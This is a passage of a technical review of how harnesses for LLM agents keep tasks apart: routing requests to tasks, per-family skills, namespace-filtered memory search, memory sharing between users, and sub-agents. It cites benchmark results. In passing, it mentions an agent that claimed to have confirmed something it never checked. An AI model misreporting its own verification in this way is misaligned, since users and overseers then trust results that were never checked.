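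Every later step depends on first matching each chat to the right task, and some products leave this to the user. ChatGPT's project-only memory setting, for example, lets a chat draw on other chats in the same project but not on anything outside it. The system doesn't have to guess which task a chat belongs to, but the separation works only if the user puts each chat in the right project, and two tasks within one project can still mix.

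If all requests arrive in one conversation, software has to work out which task each one belongs to. *Membox* (2026) points out that an agent must decide whether a message continues the current topic before it sees the next message. The user's next message might make clear which Q4 spreadsheet they meant, but by then the agent may have changed the wrong one.

### The Resumption Context Manager

The module that Chang and colleagues built for Switch-SWE, their task-switching benchmark, follows most of this procedure. It is a plug-in for the OpenCode harness that changes only the text the model receives, leaving the stored conversation and the files unchanged.

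Its first part, a router, makes an extra model call for each user message to compare it with a list of known tasks and with earlier user messages. The comparison uses the goal, any direct mention of a task, file paths and names from the code. The router then assigns the message to one or more tasks, and the assignment holds until the next user message.

The module groups each user message with the actions and tool results that followed it. When a task resumes, the module supplies the groups that belong to that task or to an explicitly related one. Shared instructions and exchanges that the router couldn't assign to any task stay visible. If the router's confidence is below 0.8, the module supplies the full history, which is what the agent would see without the router.

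The second part writes a note for each task, with its goal, constraints, progress, pending work, relevant files and open questions. The note separates what the user required, what a tool showed and what the agent only claimed. This should help with errors like the one Woolford and Suzuki found, where an agent said it had confirmed something it had never checked. The entries for constraints and progress also cite the messages they came from. The module keeps the user's messages and the most recent exchanges word for word, and drops older actions and results only if the note covers them.

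A compaction summary written during one task could omit information about the others. The module therefore gives OpenCode's summariser the full available history and tells it to preserve the requirements and unfinished work of every task, including suspended ones.

The table shows the percentage of the 200 Switch-SWE tasks that each version solved.

| Model | Version | Uninterrupted | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
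| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode alone | 46.5 | 31.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | + router | 45.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | + router and notes | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode alone | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | + router | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | + router and notes | 49.5 | 48.5 |

For both models, the module nearly eliminated the drop in scores caused by switching tasks. It hardly changed the scores for uninterrupted work, so it doesn't seem to make the agents better at programming in general. It also didn't give them extra time, since its model calls counted towards the time limit.

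With the full module, DeepSeek solved 31 more tasks when switching. That gain is significant by McNemar's test even if all 200 tasks changed outcome. GLM-5.3 solved 11 more, which is significant only if no more than 26 tasks changed outcome. The notes alone added nine tasks for DeepSeek and four for GLM-5.3, which could easily be chance, so the evidence is stronger for the router than for the notes.

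Chang and colleagues tested only two models, both in OpenCode. They also don't report how much the router shortened the input, so part of the gain may come from reduced saturation. A tester could check this by giving the agent an equally short history that isn't separated by task, such as the most recent exchanges from all five tasks. If that worked as well as the router, input length would be the main problem.

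Routing was also easy for the router in this test, because every message in Switch-SWE names the copy to work in. The results therefore don't show how often a request like "update the Q4 spreadsheet" would be routed correctly.

### One skill for each family of tasks

A harness can also keep separate records of what the agent has learned. Each record is a skill, meaning a set of written instructions, and it usually covers a family of similar tasks rather than a single task.

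*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which repaired short programs from nine families, such as programs that mishandled the boundaries of a range. In each of a run's 12 rounds, the model repaired four programs from one family, then used the visible test results to propose a new skill of up to 360 characters. An acceptance gate compared the old and new skills on four other programs. Hidden tests from all nine families measured the agent's performance before the first round and after every round.

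In the first eight runs, the gate accepted one skill per run, always for the boundary family in the first round. When the agent used this skill for every task, its score on boundary tasks rose by 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its scores on four other families fell by 0.117 to 0.461.

Cheng and colleagues then recombined the stored outputs without running the model again. They took the boundary repairs made with the new skill and all other repairs made without it. The proposed skills, the gate's decisions and the programs were therefore identical, and only the reach of the skill differed:

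| Where the agent used the skill | Average score |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.713 |
| Nowhere (no learning) | 0.775 |
| Boundary tasks only | 0.816 |

The last figure follows from the gain of 0.398 in one of nine families. That gain raises the average across families by 0.044, and because only 12 of the 13 scores came after the update, the average across all 13 rises by 0.041. Restricting the skill couldn't have harmed the other families in this comparison, because their outputs came from the agent without it. The experiment measures the damage from sharing the skill, which was larger than the gain.

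The gate didn't prevent that damage because it can only test families the agent has already encountered. It accepts a skill only if scores on the current family's private tests improve by more than chance would explain. Scores on visible tests, on checks of how a program's outputs relate to one another, and on all earlier families also must not fall by more than 0.02, again allowing for chance. The first round has no earlier families to check.

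Cheng and colleagues then did 27 full runs in random order, three starting with each family. The agent now used its own skills throughout, so each change could affect what it learned next. In the table, a harmful skill is one that lowered the next hidden score.

| Memory and gate | Average score | Final test | Skills accepted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.793 | 0.764 | – | – |
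| One shared skill, strict gate | 0.785 | 0.743 | 12 | 6 |
| One shared skill, no gate | 0.696 | 0.678 | 324 | 168 |
| One skill per family, strict gate | 0.848 | 0.862 | 63 | 0 |
| One skill per family, looser gate | 0.884 | 0.953 | 287 | 11 |
| One skill per family, almost no gate | 0.871 | 0.940 | 321 | 24 |

With the strict gate, separate skills beat the shared one by 0.063 on average (95% interval 0.037 to 0.094). The strict gate also rejected many useful skills, and the looser gate did better. It accepted a skill if the average score on visible tests rose for the current family and did not fall for earlier ones. A bad skill in its own slot can harm only one family, so the harness can risk accepting more skills. With a shared skill, accepting everything was the worst choice.

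It is still worth checking a rewritten skill before adopting it. In *EvoGuard*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite the skill for a family of tasks after each task in ALFWorld, the simulated home. Of 1,137 rewrites, 42.2% performed worse than the skill they replaced and 50.0% performed better. The researchers then trained a model to choose between the old and new skill by reading them, which takes much less work than running tests. Agents succeeded 56.5% of the time with this selector, 45.5% when they accepted every rewrite, and 36.7% with no skills.

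Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no difference between scores, which were 0.914 with either shared or separate skills and 0.909 without learning. The model had less room to improve, and 417 of its 972 attempts to write a skill produced nothing usable, mostly because they hit the output limit. With only one or two accepted skills in 27 runs, the experiment barely tested where to store them. The result may still suggest that separate skills add little when the model already does the tasks well.

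Labels alone don't seem to work quite as well as separation. In another comparison, Cheng and colleagues told the agent which family its task belonged to and gave it either that family's skill or all the stored skills with family labels. The final score was 0.028 higher with the single skill, though the 95% interval only just excludes zero. *SkillsVote* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hard command-line tasks. Showing the agent an entire early skill library added 3.3 points on some tasks and lost 6.7 on others. When skills were chosen for each task, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points.

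### When the harness has to guess

In those 27 runs, the harness was given each task's family. Cheng and colleagues then tried a simple classifier that inferred the family from the form of a program's inputs and outputs. With the classifier, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810, still above the 0.793 scored without learning. On the 486 final tasks, the agent received the right learned skill 91 times, a wrong one 43 times and the initial skill 352 times.

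The harness needs a rule for when to trust such a guess. If the right record improves the result by G, the wrong one worsens it by L, and the guess is right with probability p, then using the record pays off when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

Cheng and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of the threshold. Deliberately supplying a wrong skill lowered the final score from 0.764 to 0.686. Some runs had no wrong skill to supply, so the loss on tasks that received one was probably nearer 0.1. The right skills raised the average to 0.862, but only 126 of the 486 tasks belonged to a family with a learned skill, so the gain on those tasks was about 0.38. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.38), or about 21%.

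That is far below the 0.8 in the Resumption Context Manager, but a wrong skill adds some unhelpful advice, while a wrong history can leave out the user's requirements. By the formula, a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if a wrong choice does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Chang and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. A model that reports 80% confidence may be right much less often than that, so builders should compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on their own requests.

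### A request goes to the wrong task

If the harness supplies the wrong history, the agent may ask for facts the user has already given, repeat finished work or open another task's files. If it also saves the result under the wrong task, both tasks' records will be wrong. Suppose the user corrects December revenue again and the router assigns the message to the engineering report. The new figure goes into the engineering record, and the sales record keeps the old one. A week later, the router may correctly identify a request for the sales report and still load the outdated figure.

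A script can catch some of these cases by comparing the files the agent changes with those listed in the task's record. If the agent edits sales_q4.xlsx during a request assigned to the engineering report, the harness should pause and ask the user. It should also keep the original log so it can move a message to the right record and rebuild the notes for both tasks.

Even a model that notices a change of topic may still treat earlier, unrelated messages as relevant. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 whether each user message changed the topic and which earlier messages were still relevant. In personal chats, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.81 out of 1 for detecting changes, yet at every change it listed at least one old message as relevant. OpenAI's o3 did this at fewer than 1% of topic changes in factual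 conversations but at 31% in personal chats. Most models also detected later changes less reliably than early ones.

Current models are probably better at this. Still, once the task has been identified, the harness shouldn't rely on the model to choose relevant messages from scratch, because a script can select them by label, as long as the labels are correct.

### A request covers two tasks

A user's message may concern more than one task, as in "Move both deadlines to Monday." If the router can choose only one task, the agent changes one deadline and reports success. The sign of this error is a message that mentions two tasks but leads to a change in only one record. The Resumption Context Manager can assign a message to several tasks and load all their histories and notes, but Switch-SWE doesn't test this ability because each of its requests concerns a single task.

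Loading both histories also brings back the risk of interference. If an instruction applies to each task separately, the harness can run it once per record. A question such as "How much revenue did we make per hour worked in December?" needs only one figure from each record, so supplying the labelled notes without the full histories should be enough.

Tasks from the same request can also end up following different versions of it while the agent works. *Richard* (2026), a voice assistant that runs tasks in the background, lets one request link several tasks, each with its own workspace and its own version of the request. It fixes that version when work begins and records later additions separately. If the version has changed by the time the result arrives, the assistant can tell whether the user needs to confirm it. Without this version tracking, an agent writing two reports could follow the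 old deadline for one and the new deadline for the other, and mark both as complete.

### A family is too narrow or too broad

If every task has its own skill, the agent has little to reuse. In *SkillGLoW*, Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of organising skills, using three models on mathematics, command-line tasks, software repair and ALFWorld. After one round of learning, success rose by an average of 2.0 points with a single document for all tasks, 5.0 points with a searchable pool of procedures, and 11.2 points with one skill per task family.

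These scores come from the same tasks that produced the skills, in streams of only 20 to 53 tasks. But after further learning, the family skills also raised the three models' average success rate on 60 new ALFWorld tasks from 73.9% to 83.9%.

Yan and colleagues grouped tasks by how the agent had solved them, not by subject. This sometimes produced poor groups. One family of eight command-line tasks, for example, included a debugging session, the recovery of a database log and a checksum built from logic gates. The family's skill fixed one task and broke another. With a different model, the same method divided the same 32 tasks into ten families of at most five tasks each.

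When a family is too broad, performance improves on some of its tasks and declines on others, even if the average doesn't change. Signs that families are too narrow are that records hold only one task, new requests rarely match an existing family, and the agent does no better on its fifth task of a kind than on its first.

When a task matches no family, the harness shouldn't use the nearest one. *EconSkills* (2026) tested web agents that looked up live economic data. On 210 tasks with no matching family, offering the closest skill lowered success from 16.7% to 11.4%, although the agent was free to ignore it. Yan and colleagues instead supply only a general skill when no family is similar enough.

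Narrow task families can share skills even when their records are separate. *Break It Down, Pass It On* found that skills drawn from a whole task tended to make agents worse on other tasks, while skills for single subtasks helped on average. An agent might need separate records for the sales and engineering reports but use the same skill to export a chart for either one.

Strict separation also discards general lessons. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories drawn only from other benchmarks. GPT-5-mini's average score over six benchmarks rose from 52.3% without memory to 56.0% with general insights, which were mostly advice on working methods, such as how to check a solution. With raw logs of commands and results, the average rose to only 53.4%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 31.5% to 27.0%.

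Zhang and colleagues found that raw records usually worked better than lessons, which seems to conflict with this. But their agents reused records from the same kinds of tasks, where the details still applied. A reasonable design would keep detailed records within each family of tasks and share only general working methods between families.

### A shared rule changes

Suppose the company decides that all reports must now give revenue in euros, and the user mentions this while the agent is working on the sales report. If the harness treats the message as part of that task, it saves the rule only in the sales record, and the agent keeps writing the other reports in dollars. Each report matches its own record, so the error shows up only when someone compares the reports with each other.

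Storing shared rules once, outside the task records, prevents this error, but copies of outdated rules can survive elsewhere. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that first learns an outdated refund policy and then the corrected one. Replacing the stored sentence doesn't update the summaries a model has already written from it.

Adding the new rule next to the old one isn't enough either. In a case from *STALE* (2026), a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and both the old and new locations were in memory. For a question worded as if the user still lived in Seattle, the search ranked the old Seattle memory first and the highest-ranked Austin memory was tenth.

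The harness can give each shared rule a version number and label every note or finished result with the versions that applied at the time. When a rule changes, the harness can find all the work that used the old version, including work on suspended tasks, and have the agent check that work before continuing.

Version numbers don't help if nobody tells the agent about the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) tests such cases by altering the databases behind an agent's apps without notice and comparing the results with tasks where nothing changed. Builders can copy this design by changing a rule partway through half of the test runs, leaving it alone in the other half, and counting how often the agent still follows the old rule when it returns to each task.

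## Limiting which stored memories a search can return

After months of work, an agent's saved memory may hold tens of thousands of notes from many projects. The harness can't load them all, so it must search them. The notes that reach the model depend on which ones the search is allowed to consider and how it ranks them.

### Similar text from the wrong place

Most memory systems search by similarity. An embedding model turns each stored record into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness turns the query into a vector too, and scores each record by

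similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the query's vector and m is the record's. The dot product q · m is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The harness then puts the highest-scoring records, often 5 to 20, into the context window.

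The formula has no term for who owns a record or whether it's still true. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from public test sets. One query asks which seasonal ingredients Monica chose at the market. A note about smoked trout, greens and a morning at the market matches it well but belongs to someone else. Another query asks for the departure date to put in an out-of-office reply, and the search finds March 7, which a later message had changed to March 14.

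They call a record admissible if the agent may use it for the current request. Admissibility depends on the question as well as the record. An old medication schedule is the wrong answer to "When do I take my metformin?", but the agent needs it to answer "How did my metformin timing change?"

A stored record can be relevant to the current task but out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents in ALFWorld, the simulated home, records of successful runs that used an older format for actions. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without these records and only 20.1% with them. After the researchers translated the outdated actions, which meant changing 19 of 877 lines, it completed 82.1%. In a case like this, repairing the records is better than excluding them, but the harness has to track which version each record came from.

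A larger embedding model doesn't necessarily help a search return fewer unneeded records. Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, built a store of 35 main records, 23 of them about coding. Similarity search found every record the agent needed, but only 9% of what it returned was needed, and this figure was the same for three embedding models of very different sizes. The figure partly reflects how many records the search returned. If the agent needs one record and gets 11, at least 10 are unnecessary. Flynt's system, Tenure, first filters by owner, topic and status, then matches names and their known variants. It passed all 77 single-question tests. But Flynt designed both the system and the tests, so the perfect score isn't strong evidence that Tenure would do as well elsewhere.

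### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose the agent is working on the sales report and searches for "December figure, Q4 spreadsheet". The store holds these five records, and the search returns two.

| | Text of the record | Project | Status | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December total in the Q4 spreadsheet: 1,947.5 | Engineering | Current | 0.91 |
| 2 | Q4 spreadsheet checked, December figure final | Engineering | Current | 0.88 |
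| 3 | December figure in the Q4 spreadsheet: $412,000 | Sales | Replaced | 0.86 |
| 4 | Correction from the user: December is $421,000 | Sales | Current | 0.79 |
| 5 | Q4 charts use the company colours | Sales | Current | 0.55 |

With no filter, the agent gets records 1 and 2, both from the wrong project.

**Filtering after ranking.** If the harness takes the top two records and then removes those from other projects, nothing is left. It has to fetch at least four candidates to keep two sales records. In general, if a fraction f of the high-ranking records belong to the right project, the harness needs about k/f candidates to keep k. If one in 50 belongs to the right project, keeping 20 records takes about 1,000 candidates.

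**Filtering before ranking.** If the harness searches only the sales records, it returns records 3 and 4, so the agent sees both the old figure and the correction. If it also excludes replaced records, it returns records 4 and 5, so the agent gets the correct figure and one harmless extra record. But if the user asks how the December figure changed, the harness must include record 3.

**Asking a model to judge each record.** A model that sees only a record's text has to guess whether the record is relevant. Record 1 doesn't name its project, and nothing in record 2 shows that it's about working hours. Record 4 doesn't mention the spreadsheet, so a cautious model might reject it even though it's the one record the agent needs. The harness could show the model the project labels, but a script can filter by those labels without a model.

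Either kind of filter works only if the labels are trustworthy. The harness should take a namespace from a known fact, such as the account the user logged into or the project they opened, rather than infer it from the wording of a note.

### How much a namespace helps

Wang and colleagues used 3,767 queries from two public benchmarks with long simulated histories to measure how filtering affects recall, the share of the required evidence that appears in the top 20 results. Each namespace held one simulated person's records.

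| Search | Recall | Queries with at least 80% of the evidence | Records scored per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store | 0.432 | 23.7% | 90,122 |
| Namespace filter before ranking | 0.533 | 31.1% | 1,551 |
| Namespace filter after ranking, top 500 | 0.531 | 31.1% | 90,122 |
| Random part of the store, similar size | 0.061 | 2.4% | 1,540 |

Filtering after ranking worked almost as well as filtering before it, provided the harness fetched 500 candidates. Filtering only the top 20 could not have raised recall, because it adds no records. Filtering after ranking also required scoring the whole store, about 58 times as many records as filtering first.

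The experiment placed all the required evidence in the right namespace, so excluding other memories could only move that evidence up the ranking. The results show how much the namespace helps under these conditions, but not what an agent loses when the answer is stored in another task's namespace.

By a rough calculation, the restricted search would lose its advantage if about 19% of the required evidence lay outside the namespace. This assumes that the full search would find the outside evidence as easily as the rest, so its recall would stay at 0.432, while the restricted search's recall would fall from 0.533 to (1 − 0.19) × 0.533, which is also about 0.432. The estimate fits a test in which Wang and colleagues corrupted the labels. The restricted search was at least as good as the full one until 20% of the labels were missing, swapped or wrongly set to exclude a record.

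Even with perfect labels, the restricted search missed nearly half of the evidence. Recall rose to 0.840 when the researchers replaced the other records in the pool with random ones, keeping the evidence and the pool size the same. Much of the remaining competition therefore comes from similar records in the same namespace. A namespace for the whole company wouldn't separate the two Q4 spreadsheets.

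The two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, did badly. They read candidate records for 72 queries without seeing the labels, and were allowed to wrongly exclude at most 1% of the required evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol could meet this limit only by keeping every record, so it caught no violations. Gemini 3.6 Flash didn't meet it at any setting the researchers tried. With a looser limit, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23% of violations but wrongly excluded 5.9% of the required evidence.

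The candidates seem to have come from a search already restricted to the right namespace, which would leave only outdated and forbidden records to catch, so this doesn't mean that models can't recognise another person's records. Outdated and forbidden records are harder to identify. When two people labelled a sample of 207 records, they agreed on ownership in all but one case, but their agreement on which records were forbidden was barely better than chance.

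The model that writes the answer may also ignore a record it shouldn't use, but it doesn't do so reliably. In 16 constructed scenarios, adding a relevant but inadmissible record made DeepSeek V4 Pro disclose the record's content 15.6 percentage points more often, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### What isolation gives up

If an agent can search only its current task's records, it can't reuse what it learned elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, measured this with a harness that gives each stored run a usefulness score, Q. The search first finds past requests similar to the new one, then ranks them by a mix of similarity and Q. After each task, the harness updates the score of every record it used:

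Q ← Q + 0.3 × (r − Q)

where r is the result. If a success counts as 1, a record that starts at 0 rises to 0.3 after one success and 0.51 after two.

Over ten rounds of practice on operating-system tasks, the agent solved 80.4% of them at least once when it could use records from other tasks, and 71.4% when it could use only its earlier attempts at the same task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions with little in common, it solved 60.6% with records from other tasks and 61.0% without them. Sharing records helps most when tasks are similar, but that is also when the agent is most likely to mistake one task's details for another's.

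Zhang and colleagues also merged the memory from the operating-system tasks with a memory from database tasks. Success on the operating-system tasks fell from 0.788 to 0.784, about two tasks in 500, and success on the database tasks stayed at 0.960. They explain that operating-system commands and database queries look so different that the similarity search excludes records of the wrong kind by itself. The result suggests that a builder can safely merge memories from tasks this different, but records about two spreadsheets with nearly the same name would both pass the similarity search.

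When Kim and colleagues examined how general insights from other benchmarks had helped their coding agents, they found that only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing an algorithm. They also describe three kinds of harm:

- **A misleading resemblance.** A memory looks similar to the new task but rests on assumptions that don't hold there.
- **False confidence.** The agent runs a check it remembers, passes it, and doesn't test what the new task requires.
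- **Good practice in the wrong place.** The agent follows a familiar routine even though it violates the new requirements.

In one failure, an agent carried a routine for writing files in the language R into a C++ task. Kim and colleagues had a model pick the best three of 20 candidate memories, but this didn't solve the problem. On three of their six benchmarks, agents succeeded 59.8% of the time with this method and 63.0% with plain similarity search. They suggest that it's hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need later.

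### Sharing between users

Two studies from late 2026 tested sharing memories between users, where a mistake can also expose private information. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate procedures from preferences. For example, agents share a procedure for writing a certain kind of code, but each looks up its own user's naming conventions.

This helped less when the user's own agent already knew more. On recorded web tasks, Qwen3.6-27B chose the right step 4.1 points more often with shared procedures when its user had no experience with the website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when users had experience with the site for about half of the tasks, and disappeared when they had it for nearly all of them. The benefit also depended on the quality of the source material. When the researchers built the memories from an agent's own attempts, good and bad,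 instead of human demonstrations, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3.

When Hu and colleagues also shared preferences between users, all four models scored lower on average than when they saw only their own user's preferences. This happened even though the researchers had labelled each preference with its owner and told the agents to treat other users' preferences only as hints. They then used a model to judge failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. In 3.4% of them, the agent had broken a requirement by adopting another user's preference. For Gemma 4-26B on coding tasks, the figure was 10.7%.

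*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, a memory system that decides how widely to share each lesson. It has four levels of sharing: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, and everyone. Private material goes to a separate writing model, which can save it only to the two levels restricted to its owner. Five simulated users worked with seven agents on coding, spreadsheet and command-line tasks. The table shows the percentage-point gain in pass rate over no memory, and how often the agents followed preferences that the user stated only in the first round.

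| Memory | Gain, all tasks | Gain, tasks tried only by other users with other agents | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each user and agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
| One store for everyone | 11.5 | 8.9 | 11% |
| Four levels | 15.3 | 13.0 | 90% |
| Four levels with periodic review | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

Agents with only a private memory kept preferences but gained little from other people's work, while those with a common store gained from that work but did not keep preferences well. Agents with four levels of memory did both. Many of these tasks came up more than once, so some of the stored lessons may have been solutions to particular tasks. In a separate test on tasks that nobody had tried before, scores rose by 10.1 points with four levels and review, compared with 5.5 with the common store.

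The researchers planted private facts in the agents' files, and at most 0.02% of their checks found one where other users could read it. Preferences leaked more often. With four levels, 4.8% of checks found a user's preference in another user's memory. The researchers also tested a review, in which a model moves lessons to wider or narrower levels and merges duplicates. With the review, the figure was 3.6%. Performance was one point higher with the review, which is within the variation between runs.

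MIXUA can make a memory visible to one user or to everyone, but to no group in between. If a lesson applies to a single team, the system must either keep it from most of the team or show it to the whole company. The users were simulated, and real people's private information is probably harder to recognise than facts planted for a test.

### Choosing the boundaries

Searches should be strictly limited by owner, because the harness can usually identify a record's owner and can't undo showing the record to the wrong person. The agent can write the search query, but the harness should fill in the owner, as Hu and colleagues' system does for preferences. The store should apply the owner filter so that no search can bypass it. Flynt found that a memory system called AgentMemory failed the tests for isolation between users. A later bug report identified a shared search function that did not filter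 records by the agent they belonged to.

Some products already have hard boundaries, but these often cover more than one task. For example, ChatGPT's project-only memory and Claude Code's notes for each repository don't separate the two Q4 reports if both belong to the same project or repository. The user would have to create a second project, or the builder would have to add a task label within the existing one.

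Limits based on topic should be less strict, because lessons from related work are often useful. Hu and colleagues tested a search that returns records about the current website first and fills only the remaining places with records from other sites. About 95% of the records it returned were about the current site, compared with 59% for a search that ignored the site. But the effect on performance was small. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right step 47.2% of the time with the site-first search and 46.2% with the other, while Gemma 4-26B scored 43.1% and 43.3%. Both models did better with either search than without sharing.

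These records were procedures. Figures, deadlines and permissions are different, because a close match from another task can be the wrong answer. The harness should search for those only within the current task, unless the user asks about another one. It should also exclude facts that have since been replaced, unless the question is about the past.

Lessons from one task can be useful in others, but if every note goes straight into a shared store, the store fills with duplicates and other people's details. In a test on coding sessions, Hu and colleagues had a model revise each user's own lessons, then passed only the changes to a second step that updated the shared store. Scores averaged 69.3 out of 100 with this method and 65.6 when the sessions went directly to the shared store. The shared stores were also smaller, with 1 to 40 entries instead of 67 to 82.

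A harness can treat this as an explicit promotion. Each new lesson starts out in its own task. Before it moves to a wider level, the harness should:

1. Remove names, figures and other details of the original task. "December revenue is $421,000" stays with the sales report, but "after a correction, check every chart that uses the figure" can move.
2. Check that the lesson improves results on at least one other task, since a single success may have been luck.
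3. Confirm that the owner allows sharing, if the lesson would reach other people.
4. Keep a link to the original record, so that the harness can withdraw the lesson if it turns out to be wrong.

A builder can also measure how often the task boundaries hide a record the agent needs. The harness can take a sample of searches that didn't return what the agent needed and repeat them offline across everything the user is allowed to see. Someone can then check whether the missing records were in other tasks. If they often were, the task boundary is too narrow or too few lessons are being promoted. If they almost never were, the builder should improve the ranking within the task.

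## Giving a subtask its own context window

Separate records and restricted searches limit what enters the agent's context window. A sub-agent limits this further by doing part of the work in its own window, so the main agent never reads most of the text that work produces.

### From brief to result

Suppose the main agent is preparing the sales report and needs to know whether any invoices are missing from the Q4 spreadsheet. It can delegate this in four steps:

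1. The main agent calls a tool that starts a sub-agent, and writes a brief as the tool's input: "Compare the invoices in the sales folder with sales_q4.xlsx. List any missing ones by number and amount. Don't change any files."
2. The harness opens a new context window with standing instructions and the brief. The conversation with the user isn't in it.
3. The sub-agent runs its own loop, opening one invoice after another. The contents pile up in its window only.
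4. It writes a final message, such as "Invoices 1047 and 1052 are missing, $3,200 and $1,150". The harness adds this to the main agent's window as the result of the tool call.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe this with the same notation as the ordinary agent loop. If m stands for the sub-agent's instructions, x for the brief and r for its final message, then

C_sub(0) = m ⊕ x

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (x, r)

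The main agent's context grows only by the brief and the final message (plus anything the main agent writes alongside the call), however many steps the sub-agent takes. The sub-agent prompt in their experiments therefore ends with a reminder to put the output, or the exact path of any file created, in the final message.

Giving a subtask its own context window only partly protects it from interference. The engineering report's deadline can't affect the invoice check if the brief leaves it out. But the main agent may still have both reports in its own window when it writes the brief, and if it names the wrong spreadsheet, the sub-agent has no conversation to check the name against.

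### Smaller windows, more tokens

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, reads 9,000 tokens of background, and then works through three subtasks of 20 steps each, at 2,000 tokens a step. If it does all of this in a single window, the window ends up with 139,000 tokens.

If the agent delegates the subtasks, each sub-agent needs its own copy of the 19,000 tokens of instructions and background, plus a 1,000-token brief. Its work adds 40,000 tokens, which brings its window to 60,000. The main agent's window holds 23,500 tokens: the original 19,000, three briefs and three 500-token results. The table also shows the case where the sub-agents need twice as many steps. Costs are for input at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with caching.

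| Arrangement | Longest window | Text in all windows | Tokens read over all calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 60 steps | 139,000 | 139,000 | 4.8 million | $2.04 |
| Three sub-agents, 20 steps each | 60,000 | 203,500 | 2.5 million | $2.10 |
| Three sub-agents, 40 steps each | 100,000 | 323,500 | 7.4 million | $4.00 |

The longest window shrinks in both cases, but the total amount of text rises because the sub-agents duplicate instructions and background. The total number of tokens read can rise or fall. A single agent rereads the first subtask's history at every step of the third. Sub-agents avoid this, but they read no fewer tokens in total if each of them takes 31 steps or more.

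Measurements differ in the same way. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that sub-agents shortened the longest context window on over 80% of tasks for stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, but used substantially more tokens overall. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) puts the usual increase in tokens at 3 to 10 times. The robot-control agent in *RobotUse* (2026) instead used fewer tokens with sub-agents, 597,000 per task compared with 2.9 million without them, and made about 41 model calls either way. As in the middle row of the table, the sub-agents did no extra work, so avoiding the rereading reduced the total. The agent succeeded in 54 of 120 runs with sub-agents and 49 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

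*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that dividing a job in two can't increase total context use if every step is known in advance and only one result has to pass between the parts. The proof leaves out duplicated instructions, and real agents don't know every step in advance. In the paper's experiments, delegating used between 9% fewer and 43% more input tokens than a single agent. Expecting a tenfold increase may therefore be too pessimistic, at least under the experiments' limit of four agents.

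### Sub-agents that know what to expect

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested whether the same written skill works better in the main window or in a sub-agent. They used tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 long tasks with human-written skills. With those skills, every model did at least as well when the instructions were loaded into the main window as when it used sub-agents.

The result reversed with new skills that specified their inputs and outputs. Sub-agents now did better, and the gain was largest for smaller models. One of these skills converts the results of a security scan into a table. Its description lists the inputs (the path of the scanner's report, the required severity level and the column names) and the output (a list of records with eight named fields). The main agent can therefore tell what to put in the brief and what will come back. The earlier finding that unneeded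 tool descriptions harmed sub-agents less also comes from tests with these new skills.

But the old and new skills differ in more than their contracts. To create the new ones, the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex three times on every task, collected the successful runs, and had other models turn them into step-by-step instructions. This worked for 64 of the 87 tasks, and they report results only for those. The agents were thus following instructions drawn from a successful solution to the same task. Both arrangements used the same instructions, so comparing them is still fair, but the comparison doesn't establish that a contract written in advance would help on a new task. Deleting the contracts from the new skills and rerunning the tasks would test the effect of the contracts themselves.

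Some skills may still belong in the main window. A sub-agent has only its own skill, so it can't combine advice from several. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B, the best arrangement kept the menus for choosing a skill in the main window and gave the chosen skill to a sub-agent. The menus contain no procedure and have no clear output, so there is little to delegate.

### What HyMem lets through

*HyMem*, from August 2026, limits what comes back from a sub-agent as well as what goes in. A planner keeps the overall goal and decides what to do next. For searches and other tool use, it starts an executor, which receives only an instruction and a short memory of which tool methods have worked. For difficult analysis, it starts an isolated reasoning session, which also receives the task's progress notes and the planner's recent history. Each returns a message with fixed fields:

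| Message from | Fields |
|---|---|
| Executor | Findings, evidence, sources, status, gaps |
| Isolated reasoning | Conclusion, supporting facts, sources, confidence, assumptions |

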